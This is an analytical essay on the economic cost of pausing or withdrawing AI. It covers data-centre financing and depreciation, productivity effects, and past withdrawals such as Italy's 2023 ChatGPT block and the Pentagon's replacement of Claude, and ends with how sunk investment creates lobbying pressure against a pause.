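Signed contracts make a pause harder for a company than for the country. Suppose a firm signs a take-or-pay contract for $10 billion of chips, and the government then withdraws AI before the manufacturer makes them. The firm may still owe the $10 billion, so it would count the whole amount as unavoidable. But if the manufacturer cancels production, the country keeps the labour, electricity and silicon that the chips would have used, and the payment only moves money from one company to another. Contracted spending therefore raises the buyer's break-even risk more than society's.

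### Who would bear the loss

Until recently these companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own earnings. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) dates the change to the third quarter of 2025, when the largest American technology firms first invested more than they earned from operations. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, expected more of the money to come from debt, especially loans from private funds, but judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

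For example, Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion against an asset worth about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but the owners would then sell the part it had vacated, and Meta would have to make up any shortfall below a guaranteed price. This arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it will add more than $5 billion in interest.

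Lenders put up 90% of the money, so a 10% fall in the site's value would wipe out the owners' share. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The Fed estimates that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and the funds that lend to them.

A guarantee like Meta's protects the lenders if one company leaves one site. A general withdrawal of AI would put hundreds of sites up for sale together, so prices would collapse and all the guarantees would fall due at once. Chips carry the same risk. Manufacturers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers have pledged as collateral for loans, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). These arrangements spread the loss from a pause over many more people but don't reduce it.

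### How long the equipment lasts

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. Slides from Columbia Business School list lifespans of four to six years for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, and 30 to 35 years for the equipment that converts power for them. Gas and nuclear power stations also last for decades.

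Software and organisational changes have no obvious lifetime, so economists assume a rate at which they lose value. American government statisticians assume that custom software loses about 33% of its value a year. For training and organisational know-how, Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel assumed 40% a year in a 2009 study, while Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou used 15% in 2013. Nobody has a good way to decide between the 40% and 15% rates.

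The table applies these rates to new assets that nobody replaces. The first three rows and the last two assume that equipment and buildings lose the same amount of value each year until they are worth nothing.

| Asset | Assumption | Value left after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networks | 6-year life | 50% | 0% |
| Chips and networks | 4-year life | 25% | 0% |
| Buildings and power | 30-year life | 90% | 80% |
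| Custom software | Loses 33% a year | 30% | 9% |
| Training and organisation | Loses 15% a year | 61% | 38% |
| Training and organisation | Loses 40% a year | 22% | 5% |
| Whole AI campus | Chips last 6 years | 63% | 25% |
| Whole AI campus | Chips last 4 years | 46% | 25% |

After six years, a new data center campus would retain about a quarter of its value, all of it in the building and the power supply. A coal plant that lasts forty years would still retain 85%.

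The equipment would keep running for longer than these values suggest, because a server halfway through its life usually works about as well as a new one of the same model. Today's servers are also young, because companies have been buying more each year. If purchases grow by half each year and every server runs for exactly six years, the average server has about four years left, compared with three if purchases had been steady. After three years without replacements, 77% of the servers would still be running, and after six years none would. As long as the boom continues, most of the equipment will be nearly new whenever a government considers a pause, which offsets some of the advantage of short lifetimes.

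### The dispute over chips

Investors disagree about whether six years is realistic. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating how long their chips would last. He argued that Nvidia was releasing better chips every year or two, so the old ones would soon be worth little. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation, the yearly loss of value in their accounts, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For a one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of computing equipment, depreciation would be about $4.7 billion a year over a six-year life and twice that over a three-year life.

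Nvidia replied that its customers assumed lives of four to six years based on how long the chips had lasted in practice, and that chips it had launched in 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that when a contract for some chips of a three-year-old model ended, it quickly found another customer at 95% of the original price. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years.

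CoreWeave's example is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers will take almost any working chip during a shortage. Outside estimates don't settle how long chips stay useful either, since some start from the companies' own numbers. The research group Epoch AI bases the server lifetimes in its model of data-centre costs partly on what the cloud companies disclose. Goldman Sachs lists the useful life of chips first among the assumptions that could change its forecast.

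A short chip life hurts shareholders but makes a pause cheaper. Chips lose value mostly because newer chips outcompete them, not because they physically wear out. An owner scraps an old chip when a new one would earn more from the same space and electricity. A freeze on new models that also stopped companies from buying newer chips would therefore keep existing ones useful for longer than companies assume in their accounts.

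### Spending that the accounts leave out

Electricity became hard to abandon because companies had changed their floor plans and working methods as well as their motors. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, studies the equivalent changes for computers and AI. National statistics mostly leave out the time that companies spend on training, new procedures and reorganisation, although it pays off later like any other investment. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity while companies are making these investments and overstates it once they start to pay off. A graph of this error over time dips and then rises, like a letter J.

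A hypothetical firm of 100 people normally produces 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, because they count the ten workers' hours but not the new procedures those workers are creating. The following year the ten return to their usual jobs, and the new procedures raise output to 106. Statisticians record the whole increase as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the previous year's work.

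Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. That figure depends on stock prices, which they used to infer how much hidden capital companies owned, and it covers several decades of computing rather than AI.

Because of the J-curve, a pause can look harmless when a firm has invested in AI but not yet seen the return. If the government withdrew AI after the first year, the ten workers would go back to their old jobs and output would recover from 90 to 100. The statistics would show an improvement, even though the firm would never get the extra six units a year it had invested to gain.

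Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for this pattern in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, and compared AI use and performance in 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, adopting AI was associated with a fall in productivity of about 1.3 percentage points. But the businesses that chose to adopt AI may already have been doing better or worse than the others. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a short-run loss of around 60 percentage points. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster afterwards.

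The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The correction increases the loss from about one point to 60, so the corrected figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it, and few factories could survive such a fall. The later gains are also uncertain because businesses that AI had ruined could not answer the second survey. The study ended before ChatGPT came out, so it covers tools such as machine vision on production lines, which may be harder to install than a chatbot.

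The most useful finding for the question of pausing is that about a third of older factories' losses came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Switching the AI off would not restore those practices, so a factory that had dropped them would have less to fall back on.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

About 18% of American businesses told the Census Bureau at the end of 2025 that they had used AI in some part of their work in the previous two weeks. A few months earlier, when the Bureau asked more narrowly about using AI to produce goods or services, the figure was about 10%. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the 2025 figure was 55%.

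The European figure looks higher because it leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least. The United States is ahead in surveys of workers rather than businesses. Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin, two economists who run such surveys, discuss the reasons in Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026).

Hours of use are a better guide to how much firms depend on AI than the number of users. Bick, Blandin and David Deming estimated that American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The share has probably risen a good deal since. However, hours of use don't measure whether people could still do the work without AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a 2024 Census Bureau study, found that many of the firms using AI had trained staff, developed new workflows or bought cloud services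 to go with it. Few had cut jobs, so the people who knew the old methods were mostly still there at that stage.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the deepest changes to come slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use those products. The last step depends on how quickly people and institutions can change, so faster research does little to speed it up. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. It performed well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an outside evaluation. Failures like this lead hospitals and regulators to demand more testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that most systems that predict how individuals will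 behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, still rely on statistical methods that are decades old.

If they are right, AI will become essential last in the places where withdrawing it would do the most harm, such as intensive care and air traffic control. Governments would then have longer to learn about the risks before the threshold for stopping rises very far. But AI can also enter these places informally. A doctor can consult a chatbot on a phone, and a programmer can use AI to maintain the software in a medical device, without a committee first deciding that the technology is safe. Official surveys of businesses may miss both uses.

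### What would still be useful during a pause

Land, buildings, grid connections and power stations would still be useful without advanced AI, because they can serve ordinary computing or other industries. But switching an AI hall to ordinary computing would waste much of what its owner had paid for. A traditional server rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack well over 100, so most of the hall's cooling and electrical equipment would sit idle. The chips have some other uses, such as weather forecasting and scientific simulation, but those uses need far fewer chips.

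Almost anyone can use electricity, so other customers could fairly easily absorb the power from a few abandoned campuses. But they would need many years to absorb the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032. If 200 megawatts is enough for 170,000 households, 183 gigawatts would be enough for about 155 million, more than there are in the United States.

Other assets need AI models but would work with the ones that already exist. They include the chips that serve customers today and most of the software, training and reorganisation that businesses have paid for. These assets would sit idle only if the existing models were withdrawn. Programs written with AI's help are a partial exception, because they would keep running without the models, although they may be harder to maintain.

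The third group pays off only if models improve or many more people use them. It includes the data centres companies are building to train stronger models, and much of the capacity covered by the leases that have not yet started. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the infrastructure would need to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within about six years to earn a 10% return. By comparison, Amazon's chief executive thinks the company's whole cloud business could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years.

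Investors seem to be betting on very large improvements that they are not at all sure will happen. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backwards from current investment to the growth that would justify it. Depending on the scenario, AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. At the low end, much of the new capacity would probably be worth less than it cost even without a pause. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to build too much and prices to collapse, as in property booms. A freeze would still increase the loss for anyone whose data centre depended on better models, but it would not be the cause of the whole loss.

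The timing of a freeze matters a lot for this third group. If a freeze began now and companies stopped building, they could still avoid most of the $10.3 trillion, because they haven't spent it yet. By 2032 they would have spent it all, and a freeze could save only the cost of replacements. But each generation lasts only six years, so those replacements would soon come due, and they would cost about two-thirds of what each campus had cost.

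## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn?

Since 2023, companies and governments have switched off several AI systems that people were already using. The losses that researchers measured were mostly small and short. Replacing Anthropic's Claude at the US Department of Defense took the longest, about seven months. But nearly everyone who lost a system could switch to another AI model, which would not be possible in a general withdrawal.

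### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off Italian users almost immediately and restored their access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The chatbot was four months old, so few businesses are likely to have rebuilt much around it.

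The best-known estimate of the damage is that Italian programmers' output fell by half. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reached it in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* by following more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days to cancel out anything that affected all three countries.

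The fall was in software releases, finished versions of a program that other people can download. A typical user in the study published one on about 2.4% of days. In the first two working days of the ban, that share dropped by 1.2 percentage points among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation. The difference disappeared over the next three working days. Italians who listed no organisation showed no clear drop, and broader measures of coding activity didn't change detectably in either group.

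A year later the same two economists replaced this study with a larger one, which did not reproduce the halving. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before the ban and four working days after it. Overall output did not change detectably. Experienced users closed slightly fewer "issues", the bug reports and small requests that make up much of a project's routine work. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced users had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise, but allow that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

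*Beyond Code* (2025) reaches a different result for beginners. It compares Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones week by week, using both the start and the end of the ban, and estimates that access to ChatGPT raised output by about 6%, with beginners gaining most. The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that close to half the work stopped.

Italians could also get round the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped in the days after it began, as did use of Tor, which hides users' IP addresses. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so they probably helped people at home more than in offices. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing one popular website on programmers who still had other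 AI help.

### The fall in share prices

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues sorted Italian companies by how much generative AI could affect their business in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023). During the ban, the shares of the more exposed companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed, and the gap was wider for smaller firms. The researchers also used similar companies elsewhere in Europe as a check, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, which has the same title.

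A loss of 9% is far too large to reflect only four weeks without a chatbot. If a company's shares are worth fifteen years of its profits, a month with no profit at all would reduce their value by about 0.6%. Investors may have expected the ban to last or to spread to other AI tools, or something else may have hit the same companies that month. The fall is better evidence of what investors thought AI would be worth to these companies in future than of any harm the ban did to their work.

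*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a follow-up by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, looked at financial analysts, whose work leaves a public record. Software that detects AI-written text suggested that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. So the block affected at least one profession, despite the workarounds.

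### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026 Claude was part of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence. The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

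Officials knew they could not withdraw Claude immediately. In February a senior official told reporters that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon and Anthropic parted (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Later that month President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered their removal within 180 days, making the deadline 2 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

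In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that the military was using in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Contractors also had to switch. One investor told CNBC that ten defence companies in his portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports.

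The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre published the Spanish version as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). The withdrawal took seven months from the order, far less time than American carriers have needed to remove Huawei equipment.

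Court rulings have meanwhile blocked the government-wide withdrawal of Claude but left the Pentagon's replacement of it in place. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the order to other agencies and the rule against contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to do so. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.

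Michael and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, have described the switch without saying how much it cost. Sankar said in October that it had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as some that anyone can download. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Both men have reason to describe the switch favorably, since Michael's department started the dispute and Sankar credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth.

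Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. Most of that gap would probably remain if the ban on Claude were lifted, because the official's complaint was that the government's platform doesn't allow AI agents or connect to email.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was at war and had to keep running software it had formally called a supply-chain risk. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

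### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The Pentagon switched from one AI model to another, so its case doesn't show whether people can still do a job without AI. The best evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some of these, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp.

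In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics had become worse at finding adenomas without AI after the clinics introduced it. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

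The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that the season, an existing trend or differences between the two periods' patients might explain the fall. Critics also said the doctors may have been more rushed in the second period, when the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI.

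A Norwegian trial has since come much closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than how often they found an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

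| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Individually, six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two did about the same.

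Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish result may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the software's help with the next patient may look less carefully at this one, and may start looking carefully again once the software is permanently withdrawn. If so, the damage would be worst in the first weeks of a withdrawal.

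The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors should have improved anyway over their roughly two years in the trial, so an unchanged result could hide some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

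Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better later. With only six doctors, though, one talented trainee could account for the difference. All these doctors had used AI for months or a few years, and nobody has yet tested doctors who have worked with it for most of a career.

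### GPT-4o and the Chinese models

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users objected because they had built their working habits around GPT-4o or had grown attached to its manner. Within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers would get it back, and he later admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Most of its users had already switched during the six months when both models were available, and only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing it on a given day.

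OpenAI could remove GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone can download and run it. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. For example, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

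According to the summary of the warning in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Chinese open weight models would take several years and billions of dollars to remove if they became established. The chairmen's foreword, however, gives those figures for earlier technology such as Huawei's network equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is close to the time the Pentagon needed.

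The chairmen make a stronger point about how hard the models are to find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product sold to other companies, which may never learn where the model came from. A government that banned a Chinese model would first have to find out who was running it, whereas an inspector can see an antenna on a tower. This makes withdrawal slow even where the model would be easy to replace. However, the chairmen want Congress to act, so they have reason to stress the difficulty, and nobody has yet ordered companies to remove these models.

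### Have withdrawals become more expensive?

| Withdrawal | How long people had used it | What they turned to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Other AI tools, workarounds, their own skills | Little or no lasting loss for programmers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | 15 months | GPT-5 | OpenAI reversed it within days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About 2 years | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Replacement took 7 months |

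Withdrawing AI was harder in the later cases, as the claim about rising thresholds predicts. But there are only three cases, and they differ in much more than their dates. An Italian programmer in 2023 used AI in a chat window beside the work, while the Pentagon had a model inside classified systems, where installing a new one would have been slow in any year. None of the three shows the same task becoming harder to do without AI over time.

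The Pentagon case supports the claim in one respect. Because the department had built Maven around a single model, it needed months to transition, which an office with a few chatbot subscriptions would not have needed. The department has since fixed this weakness by installing several models.

That repair suggests that giving up one supplier is probably getting easier, while giving up all AI may be getting harder. There are more good rivals than in 2023, and companies such as Palantir sell software that lets customers switch between them. But easy switching also encourages organisations to use AI for more of their work. The Pentagon was becoming more dependent on AI in the same months that it became less dependent on Claude. Vincent quotes another official, who tells staff not to bring in any product that they haven't run through AI at least once.

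### Losing one supplier and losing them all

The insurer from the earlier example lost little by giving up its model when a close substitute remained. Suppose it can now use any of three rival models, worth 120, 115 and 110 a year more than its old method. If they are withdrawn one at a time, starting with the best, the first two withdrawals each cost the insurer 5 a year, but the third costs it 110 because it has to return to the old method. Anyone who had seen only the first two withdrawals would expect the third to cost about 5 as well.

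Switching suppliers also leaves most complementary investments in use. Maven's links to intelligence data and the training of its users kept their value because another model could replace Claude. Without any model, they would have gone unused. OpenAI, Google and xAI had enough spare capacity to take on the Pentagon's work, but they might not have had enough chips to serve every Claude customer in the world if all of them had switched in the same month.

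Some losses would be smaller, however, if everyone gave up AI at once. Italian companies that lost ChatGPT in 2023 still had to compete with French and German companies that had kept it, and part of the fall in share prices may have come from investors expecting them to lose customers to those competitors. In a general withdrawal, no company would have that advantage, but companies would still lose whatever AI had contributed to their work.

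The Norwegian doctors come closest to showing how large that remaining loss might be, since they had no other AI to turn to. They coped well, but they had never stopped doing the job themselves. The software only marks suspicious spots. The doctor still steers the camera, looks at the screen and removes the polyp, and so practises the old method with every patient. A clerk at an insurer whose AI settles claims from start to finish doesn't get that practice.

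## Do these investments create political pressure against a pause?

Companies that have invested in AI have more to lose from a pause, so they have more reason to lobby against one. Some politicians already argue that stopping would do too much damage to the American economy. But by most estimates, American growth would probably slow without turning negative if companies stopped building data centres. A large fall in share prices could do more damage. Public opinion mostly pushes the other way, since many people want AI to develop more slowly.

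### How a policy creates its own defenders

Coate and Morris (American Economic Review, 1999) argue that introducing a policy can make it harder to repeal because people invest in order to benefit from it, and will then pay more to keep it. The usual explanation is that those who benefit will lobby to keep the policy, but *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) found this incomplete. Farmers organised well enough to defend a subsidy could have lobbied for it before it existed, so their lobbying doesn't show that introducing the subsidy changed anything.

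In their model, a firm operates in one of two sectors in each of two periods and pays a fixed cost each time it switches. A policy makes one sector more profitable but costs the public more than it gives the firm. In the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The politician cares about the contribution and the country's total wealth.

Suppose the policy is permission to deploy AI. A bank earns 100 a year with its old methods. If it reorganises around AI, it earns 130 while AI is legal and 60 if it isn't. Reorganising costs 20, and so does going back. The bank's use of AI also exposes other people to an expected harm of 80 a year.

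Before the bank reorganises, permission to use AI is worth 130 − 20 − 100 = 10 to it. Afterwards, permission is worth 50, because a ban would leave the bank with 100 − 20 = 80 instead of 130. The difference of 40 is twice the cost of moving, because the bank has already paid 20 to adopt AI and would have to pay another 20 to go back if AI were banned.

Allowing AI makes the country poorer by 70 before the bank reorganises and by 30 afterwards (the harm minus the bank's gain). If the politician values a contribution as highly as the same amount of national wealth, the bank would have to offer 70 before reorganising to gain 10, so it doesn't try. After reorganising, it has to offer only 30 to gain 50. AI is therefore legal in the second year only if it was legal in the first, although the country would be better off without it in both years.

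| | Bank using old methods | Bank reorganised around AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of permission to the bank | 10 | 50 |
| Harm that justifies a ban | 10 | 50 |
| Harm at which the politician actually bans AI | 20 | 100 |

The second row rises for the same reason as the insurer's break-even risk. Lobbying then doubles the threshold. If the politician would give up γ of national wealth for a contribution of 1, the threshold is 1 + γ times the value of permission. When the harm is between 50 and 100, the politician refuses a pause that would make the country better off. This is the avoidable kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis thought was rare.

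Coate and Morris make some strong assumptions. Only the firm lobbies, because each citizen loses too little to organise. If citizens could also lobby, policies that made the country poorer would not survive in the model. Voters can't elect someone less open to lobbying, because all the candidates have the same preferences. When many firms benefit from a policy, each would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying, so the lobbying may not happen.

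The last problem is smaller for AI than for most industries, because a few companies own much of the capacity. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In May 2026 technology billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to Fortune. But companies with large investments don't always resist limits. Anthropic called for guardrails on the whole industry when it delayed its next model.

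### Would the prospect of a pause discourage investment?

The bank reorganised because it expected AI to stay legal. If it had known that AI would be legal for only one year, it would have expected to earn 110 in the first year and 80 in the second, a total of 190. Keeping its old methods would have earned it 200, so it would not have reorganised, and a year later it would have had little reason to lobby.

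However, the bank has to believe that the government will really ban AI next year. A promise to do so isn't convincing, because the bank can see that the politician will give in once the bank has reorganised. Coate and Morris describe this as a problem of commitment. It can also prevent useful experiments, since a government might refuse a one-year trial that would benefit everyone because it doubts that it could end the trial.

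A moderate chance of a pause may not discourage much investment. If the bank thinks the probability of a ban in the second year is q, reorganising earns it 240 − 50q on average, excluding any lobbying costs. It will reorganise unless it thinks a ban is at least 80% likely. A lower probability would be enough to deter investment in a less profitable project.

Firms may also wait to invest until they know whether a pause is coming. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey 2016) describes a firm that stops investing while it is unsure about a coming tax change, then carries out the postponed projects once it knows the outcome. Talk of a pause that never comes could therefore delay investment in AI without preventing it.

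The same mechanism can make a temporary restriction permanent. Coate and Morris use it to explain how lenders such as the World Bank can permanently change a country's policies by attaching a temporary condition to a loan. While the condition applies, firms leave the sector that the old policy favoured, and afterwards nobody will pay enough to bring the policy back. A ban on AI could persist in the same way if it lasted long enough for a bank that had adopted AI to rebuild its old methods. This gives AI companies a reason to oppose even short pauses. The effect may be weaker for AI than for a tariff, though, because any progress in AI during the pause would make returning to it more attractive.

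### The argument that America can't afford to stop

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has made this argument most prominently. According to Longport, The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 November 2025 that AI-related investment might have accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first half of the year. Sacks cited the report on X and said that a reversal would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reports that he then denied he was supporting a bailout. Earlier that month he had ruled out rescuing individual AI companies, saying that if one fails, "others will take its place", according to Asianet Newsable.

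In May 2026 he went further, saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had accounted for 75% of growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) found support for this figure in official statistics. The economy grew at a 2% rate, and investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that.

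AI investment's share of growth is very different from its share of the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 102, and AI investment accounts for 1.5 of the increase. If that investment stayed at its new level and everything else kept growing as before, the economy would still grow by about 0.5 the following year. AI investment would have to fall to pull growth below that.

The 75% figure also does not account for imports. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP. Some of the software and research in the official category is also unrelated to AI.

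Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He added that growth would probably not have been close to zero without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more (Fortune, 2025).

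Sacks's argument concerns the money spent on building AI, whereas the insurer in the earlier example would lose the benefits of using it. A government could replace the lost construction spending by building roads or power lines, but that wouldn't help a hospital that had lost its AI system. However, "stopping progress" would only freeze AI at its current level, so the hospital would keep its system.

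### What would a reversal cost the economy?

Furman (2026) tested this argument in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He entered the amount by which data-centre investment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of this excess was spent on imports. In the model, the central bank adjusts interest rates in response to inflation and spare capacity, and people base their expectations on past patterns, not on what they think AI will be able to do.

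The buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6% and reduced unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", though he stresses that the estimate comes from a single model.

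The simulation also shows how delaying a pause would change its cost. If data-centre investment stays at 1.6% of GDP, the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, its contribution to GDP rises from 0.3% to 0.45% by the end of 2028. If investment keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the contribution reaches 0.7%. Ending the buildout two years later would therefore cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much, though the cost would still be fairly low. These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a general withdrawal.

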